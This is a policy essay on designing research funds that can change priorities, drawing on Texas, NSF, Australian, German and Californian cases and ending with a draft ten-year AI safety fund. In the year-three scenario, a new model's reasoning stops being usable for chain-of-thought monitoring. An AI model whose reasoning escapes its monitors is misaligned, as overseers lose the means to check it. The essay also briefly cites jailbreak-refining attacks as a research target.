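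The commission last reviewed the institute in 1999, when it was a smaller body called the Texas Cancer Council. If the 2029 date holds, the institute will have existed for 22 years before its first review under its current name. Each postponement delayed the review that is supposed to inform legislators' decision on whether to keep the institute. They may still have been right to keep it, since it had money to spend and wide support. In this case, the record fits Kysar's criticism better than Hamilton's hopes.

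A review might have missed changes in the science anyway, because none of the 16 general criteria that Texas law gives the commission covers them. The criteria cover such things as efficiency, complaints, cybersecurity and how far an agency has achieved its goals.

The institute's oversight committee must set priorities for each grant programme every year, as the legislature prescribes, and consider them when awarding money. This is a better device because it lets the institute change its approach to cancer without putting its existence at stake.

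### Ten years for each centre

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most fields outside medicine, puts the time limit on the award. Its Science and Technology Centers are large university-led research partnerships that may work on any subject NSF supports. Under the rules in NSF's *Science and Technology Centers*, a centre receives five years of support and may win five more, up to a maximum of ten. NSF reviews each centre every year, and in the fourth year outside experts visit and judge whether it should continue. If it fails, it has one year to close on reduced funding. Otherwise, it winds down during its ninth and tenth years.

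Directors of past centres may apply again only with a substantially different topic. NSF returns without review any proposal that only extends an old centre's work to "a slightly larger scope or a new geographic area". The programme has no end date. NSF held the programme's first competition in the 1989 fiscal year and was still inviting proposals in 2024, when it offered up to $30 million a year for as many as five new centres.

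NSF's early Science and Technology Centers could last 11 years. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the National Science Foundation's Science and Technology Centers Program* (1996) examined the first 25 and found that some of their original topics were still timely, others had matured, and some centres had already moved towards related research. A few had accomplished their goals early, so the panel thought a shorter award might be appropriate. It recommended ten years, and that existing centres be free to compete again. NSF's present rule is stricter, because it stops a successful director from winning another ten years for the same subject.

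Under the old rules, a centre applied for renewal in its third year and, if it was rejected, had two more years to close. The current one-year phase-out frees money sooner, but a doctoral student who joins a centre in its third year could lose her support before she finishes.

NSF also limited each centre in a sister programme, the Engineering Research Centers, to ten or 11 years of funding. *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) reports a survey of the directors of all 33 centres whose NSF support had ended. Well over 70 per cent replied. Of the 33 centres, 27 were still running, but more than 80 per cent had less money than before, and 62 per cent had fewer faculty members taking part.

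About two-thirds of the surviving centres reported starting new programmes in response to changes in their field of research or the industry they served. But most were doing more short-term, applied work, because they depended more on companies. Basic research was among the hardest activities to fund. The end date pushed centres to change direction, but towards work they could get funded.

Sixty per cent of the directors who had lost their grants, and so had reason to oppose the limit, thought ten years was long enough to establish a centre and change how a university did engineering research. The directors instead complained about how suddenly the money stopped, even though NSF had been reducing it for two years.

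### Priorities that lapse in Australia

Australia's Medical Research Future Fund combines a lasting endowment with priorities that expire. The fund, created by the Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015, reached its target of A$20 billion in 2020 and pays for research from its earnings. An expert advisory board must write a new strategy every five years and a new list of priorities every two years. The health minister must take the current list into account when deciding what to support. The priorities can therefore change without amending the law or putting the capital at risk.

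The board has published lists since 2016, and subjects such as primary care and the health of Indigenous Australians have appeared repeatedly. They may well deserve their place, but a fixed cycle makes it easy for the board to start from the previous list, as Congress for years started from the previous AIDS share of the NIH budget.

Ministers have also promised money for ten-year "missions" that outlast the priority lists, including A$150 million for stem cell therapies and A$500 million for genomics. If the board dropped stem cells from its priorities after two years, a government that kept its promise would keep paying for them for another eight. The minister only has to take the priorities into account, so the board can't stop a minister from funding other things. In the fund's early years, critics objected that ministers were awarding large grants without open competition.

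### Institutes that can lose their funding

Germany's federal government and states jointly fund the Leibniz Association's nearly 100 research institutes, museums and libraries. Outside scientists evaluate each institute, normally every seven years. The association's senate then advises the governments on whether to keep funding it, and the governments decide. Evaluators may re-evaluate an institute with serious weaknesses after only a few years.

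Governments seldom carry out the threat to end joint funding, but they have done so. The Hamburg economics institute HWWA lost its joint funding and closed at the end of 2006, and the national economics library took over its library. In 2016 the senate recommended ending joint funding for ZB MED, a medical library in Cologne, which survived with money from its home state and the federal health ministry.

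Most institutes pass, but the reason is unclear. Directors may correct problems before the evaluators arrive, so the reviews could work even when no institute fails. Directors may also learn what evaluators like to see. Evaluators mainly judge an institute's quality, so a very good institute in a declining subject could pass repeatedly.

Leibniz institutes cannot evaluate themselves, unlike the Texas officials who could ask for their own deadline to be moved. But politicians still make the final decision, and the state that hosts an institute has a reason to protect local jobs.

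### What reviewers told CIRM

CIRM's board commissioned the Institute of Medicine's review in 2011, and donors paid almost $700,000 for it, according to CIRM's *Institute of Medicine Report Praises Stem Cell Agency*. Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, led the 13-member committee, which reported in December 2012.

The IOM committee that reviewed CIRM, California's stem cell agency, thought "far too many" of the agency's board members represented organisations that received or benefited from its money (California Stem Cell Report, *Excerpts from the IOM Report on the California Stem Cell agency*, 2012). The committee wanted most board members to be independent, with no institution guaranteed a seat. It also proposed replacing CIRM's advisory groups with one Scientific Advisory Board of experts from outside California, appointed by CIRM's president. Since CIRM's grants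 go to Californian institutions, these advisers could recommend a change of direction without expecting to gain from it.

In January 2013 the board agreed on a response, which California Stem Cell Report compared with the advice:

| Institute of Medicine's advice | CIRM's response |
|---|---|
| A majority of independent board members, with no guaranteed seats | Rejected |
| One Scientific Advisory Board of outside experts | Broadly accepted, with details still to settle |
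| No board members on the group that reviews grants | Members stay and lead some public discussions, but stop voting in closed sessions |
| Treat non-financial interests, such as a personal link to a disease, as conflicts | No change planned |
| Abolish public appeals against negative reviews | Staff to handle appeals in private |

Thirteen of the 29 board members, all from institutions that received CIRM money, agreed to abstain from all votes on grants. Three more members with ties to such institutions could still vote on grants to other institutions. All 29 would continue to vote on which subjects each funding round should cover. The new rule changed who voted on individual awards but not who chose the priorities, which is where lock-in would begin.

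The board couldn't create an independent majority on its own because Proposition 71 fixed the seats. It would have needed a bill, which could also have brought in changes the committee had never proposed. California Stem Cell Report suggested that CIRM did not welcome that prospect. Even after the compromise, conflicts of interest and the procedure for avoiding them kept most members out of the Fanconi anaemia vote in 2026.

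Advice on research had more effect. In 2010 an earlier panel of outside experts urged CIRM to work more with scientists elsewhere, and CIRM created a programme for such partnerships the following year. According to the Institute of Medicine, the panel's advice also helped to shape the 2012 plan, which moved money towards clinical trials. CIRM's managers could carry out this kind of advice themselves, without any board member having to give up a seat.

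### Moving money inside a fund

Germany's Max Planck Society, which runs more than 80 institutes, mostly for basic research, can change subjects when a director retires. Each director heads a department within an institute and has wide freedom to choose what the department studies. When the director retires, the department normally closes, and the society can then appoint a successor in the same field, choose another field, or use the money elsewhere.

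Sometimes the society changes the direction of a whole institute. In 2007 it turned its history institute in Göttingen into one for the study of religious and ethnic diversity, despite protests from historians. That year it also turned its institute in Plön, which had studied lakes and rivers, into one for evolutionary biology.

This works partly because the person with the most to lose is already leaving. A sitting director keeps the security that attracted her, and her successor's subject is open. But change is slow, because a director appointed at 45 may lead the same department for 20 years or more, and the society cannot choose when directors retire. Junior researchers have to leave even if their work is going well. The society's own scientists also help choose new directors and may prefer subjects close to their own.

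**Stopping projects early.** CIRM could redirect money it had already awarded if projects fell behind. In 2011, about 18 months after its 14 disease teams began work, CIRM asked panels of clinical experts to assess them. The president and staff then left 12 projects unchanged, revised the goals of a heart project, and ended a brain tumour project that had missed its milestones. But a team that met its milestones using a method the field had abandoned would pass this kind of review.

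**Keeping money unassigned.** In 2012 CIRM still had $856 million not assigned to any programme, two-thirds as much as it had awarded up to then. This money made the new clinical plan possible. A young fund gives up little by holding a reserve, but applicants press managers to commit it, and legislators may treat an unspent balance as spare money. CIRM could hold so much because the state constitution barred legislators from taking it.

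**Recompetition.** A fund can also make teams compete again for money they already have. Engineering Research Centers could apply for a second period if they offered a substantially new vision, but only three of the 33 succeeded, and only one of those completed a full second term. Many centres in the first four groups spent their last years applying for another award instead of looking for other sources of money, and all the centres that later disbanded came from those groups.

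**Freedom for grantees.** The National Academies panel recommended that NSF let the directors of Science and Technology Centers move money and staff among projects and partner institutions within set limits, with a defined procedure for larger changes. NSF now expects centres to keep "a flexible and agile research plan". With this freedom, a researcher can change direction in weeks, but she is unlikely to move the money out of her own field.

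**Exceptions.** A clause like CIRM's "vital research opportunity" lets a fund admit work outside its priority by a vote. The clause may go unused if the voters work in the favoured field. But if it is too easy to use, the priority loses its force, as CIRM warned in 2008.

### Who gets in through the opening?

The main objection to all these devices is that politicians with other aims and grantees who want the money can also use them, even if they were made for scientists. CIRM had reason to fear this after years of lawsuits and hostile bills over embryonic research. But keeping legislators out also protected the board members whose institutions received grants. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought the limits on amending Proposition 71 had shielded CIRM from interference in a controversial field but had also made it harder to learn from experience.

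In Texas, by contrast, politicians could freeze the institute's grants and replace its leaders within a year. They used that power to restore peer review, without telling the institute which cancer research to prefer. But few people oppose cancer research, and such power is much more dangerous to a fund whose subject divides the parties, as the cancellation of NIH grants in 2025 showed.

| Device | Who decides whether to use it | What they did |
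|---|---|---|
| Texas sunset date | Legislators | Postponed the cancer institute's date twice |
| NSF's ten-year limit | Nobody, because the date is fixed in advance | Ended support for each centre on schedule |
| Australian priorities | An expert board, but the minister chooses the spending | Issued regular lists alongside ten-year promises |
| Leibniz evaluation | Federal and state governments, on scientists' advice | Usually continued funding, with a few withdrawals |
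| Max Planck retirements | The society, once a director leaves | Changed the subject of departments and some institutes |
| Reform of CIRM's board | The board and legislators | Accepted advisers but kept the guaranteed seats |

Devices rarely worked when the people who had to use them stood to lose by it. CIRM's board would not give up its own seats, and the Texas institute asked for more time. The fixed NSF date and the Max Planck retirements avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to end a programme. Somebody still has to choose what comes next, so these devices reduce the risk of capture without removing it. NSF makes that choice through a competition across all fields, in which past directors cannot simply repeat their old proposals.

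A fixed review date also limits political opportunism. A governor who dislikes a line of research cannot bring its review forward, although he may happen to be in office when the date arrives. What legislators can change at that point matters just as much. Renewing an agency takes a bill, and lawmakers can use the bill to change other things. The 2017 extension in Texas also gave the institute new investment powers and changed how it calculated the limit on spending for cancer prevention. These amendments were modest, but a hostile majority could have made larger ones. In Australia, a new priority list cannot affect the endowment, whatever the board writes.

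Outside scientists are not a complete safeguard either. Someone who can't rewrite a fund's priorities may still be able to choose the people who do. The Australian minister appoints the advisory board, and CIRM's president was to choose its external advisers. Outside experts from the same field may also favor that field. Out-of-state stem cell biologists would not have depended on CIRM's money, but they would still have had reason to think that stem cell research deserved it.

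## How could an AI safety fund be written so that it can change direction?

Suppose a legislature decides to spend $100 million a year for ten years on AI safety research. Governments already find sums like this. In October 2026 the UK announced another £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is harder to commit the money for ten years without tying it to the research methods chosen in the first year.

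A good draft would guarantee the fund's size and lifespan in law, define its purpose by the harm it should prevent, and leave research methods to a list that lapses unless an expert panel renews it. Such a fund could move money out of a failed method within two years. Some of the clauses that allow this would also make it easier for a hostile government to redirect the fund.

### Naming the harm or the method

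The drafters could define the fund's purpose in either of two ways:

- **By method:** research that trains AI models to write mathematical proofs that other systems are safe.
- **By problem:** research to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether it comes from misuse, error or a system pursuing goals that nobody intended.

A decision at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) shows how each wording would work. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to provide mathematical guarantees for AI systems. The agency had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning, or further training of existing models. ARIA (2025) set a 1 October deadline for bids, and the winning team would have worked until the end of 2027. But leading models improved faster than the programme's director, David Dalrymple, had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire the necessary abilities anyway. In ARIA's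 *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recounts telling colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. A fund with the method wording would have had to continue the fine-tuning or ask legislators to amend the law, while a fund with the problem wording could have switched at once.

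A broad purpose clause would also have allowed a more debatable change. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says a second reason for the new plan was that international agreement on ARIA's proposed safety procedure had become less likely. The programme therefore turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. That may be a good use of the money, but it differs considerably from the original aim, and a broad clause would let managers make such a change without asking anyone outside.

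The problem wording is still the better choice. In *Scientific Grant Funding*, Azoulay and Li (2020) advise funders to set topics only when they can specify the result they want, as a defence agency often can, and otherwise to let applicants propose them. Nobody can yet specify what a solution to AI safety would look like.

Broad wording alone won't keep a fund open to rival ideas, however. Azoulay and Li write that for many years NIH's Alzheimer's funding focused on one hypothesis, that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid cause the disease, at the expense of others. Defining the funding by the disease, and not by a theory of its cause, didn't prevent this. The drafters should therefore cap any single method at 40 per cent of project money.

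They also have to say what counts as serious harm. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), the draft agenda of a philanthropic programme, notes that "AI safety" is not a well-defined term. *Whose Safety?* (2026) shows that the definition affects which research is included. AI developers' safety frameworks concentrate on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so research on discrimination falls outside them. The *International AI Safety Report* is broader and covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

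The fund's law should use the broader definition, and the panel's list can then narrow it. A narrow definition in the law would keep the money concentrated, but correcting it would take an act of the legislature.

### Keeping out relabelled work

A broad purpose invites researchers to describe ordinary AI work as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, name grant applications as one cause of such relabelling, along with company public relations and a habit of treating whatever safety teams publish as safety work. The fund could ask every applicant four questions:

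1. Which serious harm would the work reduce, and by what steps?
2. Would a more capable model do better on your measure of success without your work?
3. Are developers likely to do this anyway before the grant ends?
4. What result would make you stop?

The first question follows *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which contains a questionnaire for researchers on how their work might reduce catastrophic risk and a recommendation that they improve safety relative to capability. The third question led Dalrymple to stop ARIA's call.

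Ren and colleagues provide a way to check the second. They gave AI models 12 tests of general ability and put the standardised scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then found the weights PC₁ along which the models differ most, which gives each model i a single score:

capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by their results on a safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation near 100 per cent means the safety test mostly measures general ability.

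Suppose three teams apply. The first wants chatbots to give answers that people prefer, and measures this with a test called MT-Bench. Scores on it had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capability, so they would probably rise anyway as models improve, and the team needs a different measure or funder. The second is building defences against prompts that another AI system refines until they break a model's safeguards. More capable models tended to resist one such attack less well (a correlation of −42.8 per cent), so progress in capability is unlikely to solve the problem. The third studies how models represent concepts. Ren and colleagues left out this area because it lacked established tests, so reviewers would have to rely on the other three questions.

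Applicants can also pick a flattering measure. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave correlations of 95.5 and 20.1 per cent on the same language test.

The fund should use these figures as a warning, not as a pass mark. They describe differences between models, but a grant might make one model safer without changing its ability. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, so staff would need to repeat the analysis every year.

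The test must cover results as well as proposals, because applicants can easily adapt their proposals. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) suggests that AI writing tools may make proposals look more like those that recently won funding. According to the Good Science Project, Stuart Schreiber, who left Harvard to become lead scientist at the research organisation Arena, concluded that the only way to win funding was to propose work that had already been done.

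A match between an applicant's work and the funder's topic is weak evidence that the grant changed the direction of the research. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* examined targeted calls by a Swedish foundation. Applicants' research moved closer to the call's topic than that of comparable scientists who did not apply, but winners and rejected applicants did not differ significantly. Perhaps the applicants were already moving toward the topic.

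Each year, outside reviewers should check a fifth of finished grants against the four answers. The fund would consider applicants last if their earlier results turned out to be ordinary capability work.

### Grant length

If equal numbers of L-year grants start each year, 1/L of the grant budget comes free annually. If a share f of the whole budget is also tied to buildings or computers for the fund's full term, the share free after t years is

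(1 − f) · min(t/L, 1)

| Grant length | Free after 1 year | Free after 2 years | Free after 3 years | Free after 3 years if a quarter is tied up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 years | 33% | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 years | 20% | 40% | 60% | 45% |

Long grants help less than their supporters often assume. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a national sample of US academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors, and the effects were small. Respondents cared much more about a grant's size than its length. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a funder can get the benefits of a long grant from a series of shorter grants with milestones, renewing or cutting each as the work proceeds.

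People choosing a field still need a longer promise than a two-year grant, so the fund should divide each year's $100 million:

- $50 million for two-year project grants.
- $25 million for five-year awards to people, who may choose their own topics within the fund's purpose. Half should go to researchers early in their careers. Azoulay and Li read Myers's work on switching costs as a sign that drawing younger scientists into a new area is cheaper.
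- $15 million for computing and shared equipment, on leases of up to three years.
- $10 million held in reserve.

Once fully running, the fund could redirect $45 million of its budget in the first year after a decision, $80 million in the second and $90 million in the third. Leasing computers costs more than buying them, but it keeps them out of the tied share of the budget. The drafters should allow an exception for security infrastructure. The 53 specialists in *Expert Survey* (2025) rated it critical but thought small grants could achieve little, and the survey recommends programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years.

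The arithmetic works only if grant start dates are spread evenly across years. A fund that spent its whole first budget on five-year grants would have no money to redirect until year six. Half of the first project grants should therefore last one year, and the first leases should run for one, two and three years. Spending on five-year awards should rise by $5 million each year. This leaves $50 million unspent in the first four years, exactly enough to pay for awards still running when the fund ends.

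Grantees also need to be able to change direction. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* finds that flexible grants may let researchers follow promising new directions. The fund could let grantees change their methods by notifying it, and require permission only for a change in the problem they work on. In return, grantees would report progress and meet staff regularly, as the AI Security Institute already requires of its grantees.

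### The reserve

Staff could spend half of the $10 million reserve on proposals that arrive between rounds. The other half would go to about ten researchers, each with a budget to give away in small grants. Manifund, a charity funding platform, uses this arrangement for AI safety. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* counts Manifund's early support for a new interpretability agenda as a success because it gave the team time and sent a signal to other funders, though this is Manifund's assessment of its own programme. People with budgets also tend to fund people they know. Capping each grant at $250,000 and publishing the reasons for it would limit the harm from this.

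One enthusiastic reviewer should be enough to approve one of these small bets, because averaging scores lets a single hostile reviewer block an unusual idea. Azoulay and Li point out that venture capitalists often let a single partner champion an early investment but require wider agreement for mature companies. A computing lease or infrastructure programme worth more than $10 million should need a two-thirds vote.

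### The priority list and the panel

A panel of 12 would keep a public list of priority questions and methods and review it every two years, to match the length of project grants. A three-year cycle would take less of the panel's time and reassure applicants, but these reviews cannot affect the fund's money, so holding them more often carries little political risk.

Lists of AI safety research priorities change quickly. In 2025, the *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of such priorities, had three areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth, the resilience of society, because misuse and malfunctions were growing. A law that copied the 2025 list would have needed amending in 2026.

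Methods on the fund's list would lapse after two years and questions after four, because methods have gone out of date faster. Renewal would take seven votes. The panel would also have to meet within 60 days if any of these things happened:

- Two independent groups reported that a listed method fails on current leading models.
- A developer disclosed that its newest model defeats the method.
- Reviewers found too few applications worth funding in a priority area.

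Ministers would not be able to call an early review. This would sometimes delay a justified review, but it would stop ministers from reopening the fund's list of priorities after every bad headline.

Of the 12 panel members, five would be AI safety researchers, four would come from neighbouring fields such as computer security and statistics, and three would have dealt with harm directly, for example as regulators or incident investigators. With five votes, the safety researchers could inform a decision without controlling it. Azoulay and Li advise against excluding everyone who might gain from a fund, citing Li's finding that NIH reviewers favour their own fields but also judge them better.

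AI companies would give evidence but have no vote. They know things about unreleased models that nobody else does, but they also have an interest in which risks look urgent. Members would serve four-year terms, with three seats opening each year. The responsible minister would fill one of the three, and the national academy of sciences would fill the other two.

The panel need not follow the *Singapore Consensus*, but it should explain in writing where its own list differs. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to that document, so it is not a neutral standard.

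The fund should be able to support proposals outside its list of priorities. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, lists 21 areas for its AI safety grants but expects to fund some work outside them, and admits that the list leans towards subjects its evaluators know. The fund could let its reviewers spend up to 30 per cent of project money outside the list by a simple majority vote. That threshold is lower than the two-thirds CIRM originally required, and the cap would keep most project money on the listed priorities.

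Exceptions can go wrong. Azoulay and Li describe a study of NIH fellowships in which people funded despite low scores later won less research money than higher-scoring applicants whom NIH had passed over. They recommend recording every exception and tracking how it turns out.

### Dropping a line of work

If the panel dropped a priority, existing grants would continue to their end. Staff without other support would get 12 months' pay to finish or retrain, and doctoral students would get up to three years. The 12 months are meant to cover an academic job search. Gnanadesikan, a US researcher who lost her grant partway through, told Scienceline's *Gold standard science* (2025) that employers advertise most academic posts a year ahead. Her supervisor could keep her on for a while only by spending money meant for other research.

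The wind-down money would come from the reserve. Without it, every specialist on the panel has a reason to defend a method that has failed, because dropping it would put colleagues and students out of work. The money also rewards people for having chosen that method, and critics will object to this.

The fund itself would end after ten years unless legislators renewed it. They would vote in year eight, so grantees would have two years' notice. If a priority ended on the same date as the fund, a vote against one method could become a vote on the whole fund.

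### Changing the law

Legislators would need a two-thirds vote in each house to cut the fund's budget, shorten its lifespan or divert its money. They would also need two-thirds to change its purpose, unless eight panel members recommended the change, in which case a simple majority would be enough. Scientists could then get the founders' wording corrected without a supermajority, but grantees still could not rewrite it alone. The panel could change grant lengths and the division of the budget after 90 days' public notice.

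Drafters should leave out any requirement that amendments further the fund's original aims. Proposition 71 had such a rule, and CIRM used it to argue against loosening its priorities.

In some countries, including the UK, a later parliament can repeal the fund's legal protection by an ordinary majority, so the state should pay each year's money into an independent trust two years ahead. Borrowing $200 million early at 4 per cent would cost about $8 million a year, less whatever the trust earned on it.

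### Year three: the main method fails

Suppose the fund spends $20 million a year, the most the cap allows, on monitoring what AI models write as they reason. Late in year three, a developer discloses that its new model reasons well without writing anything useful for monitoring. The panel must then meet within 60 days. Even if all five safety researchers on it vote to keep funding the method, the other seven members can end the funding.

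Half of these grants end that year, which frees $10 million for year four. The rest end a year later, and until then those teams can switch methods by sending a notice. If the fund had awarded five-year grants in year one, $40 million would have stayed tied to the method in years four and five. If the law had named the method, the panel would have had to persuade two-thirds of both houses to change it.

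The panel could be wrong. Researchers have already repaired some models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and a team with a promising repair would lose its priority in this case. The team could still apply for the money set aside for work outside the list. Supporting thirty doctoral students at $80,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, about a quarter of the annual reserve.

### Year four: a hostile government

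Late in year four, a government that dislikes the fund takes office with 55 per cent of the seats in each house, short of two-thirds. If the constitution lets it repeal the law anyway, the trust still holds the money for years five and six, plus the $50 million saved during the slow start. The fund could run normally for two more years and honour every five-year award.

A patient government would try to redirect the fund instead. It could appoint one panel member a year, so by the review in year eight it would have four of the 12. A priority lapses unless seven members vote to renew it, so the government would need only two other members to vote against renewal or be absent. Its appointees could then use the fund's broad purpose to redirect it, interpreting "serious harm" to mean whatever the government wanted to emphasise, without any change to the legislation.

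Fast turnover would also let anyone who took control of the panel redirect the fund. Within two years, they would have chosen all the project grants. In the second year, only $15 million would still go to holders of five-year awards made before the takeover. Ministers could not cancel those awards, because the law would let only the fund end a grant. The fund would have to do so in writing, for a breach or repeated missed milestones, whereas Gnanadesikan never learned why she had lost her grant.

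| Clause | Main method fails | Hostile government |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose defined by problem | Helps: no amendment needed | Hurts: new appointees can reinterpret it |
| Two-year project grants | Help: money comes free quickly | Hurt: a captured panel gets it just as quickly |
| Five-year awards to people | Hurt slightly: holders may stay with the old method | Help: money stays with people already chosen |
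| Reserve and unspent money | Help: pay for new ideas and wind-downs | Hurt: look like spare cash |
| Priorities that lapse | Help: the method's defenders must win a vote | Hurt: six members can end a priority by withholding votes |
| Two-thirds rule and trust | Little effect | Help: protect the money |
| No early reviews called by ministers | Little effect | Helps: the government must wait |

The test suggests two changes to the draft. Renewal should take a majority of the votes cast, so that absences and empty seats no longer count against a priority. The drafters should also move $10 million a year from project grants to five-year awards. The fund could then redirect $86 million within three years of a decision, down from $90 million, but the amount still out of a captured panel's reach in its second year would rise from $15 million to $21 million.
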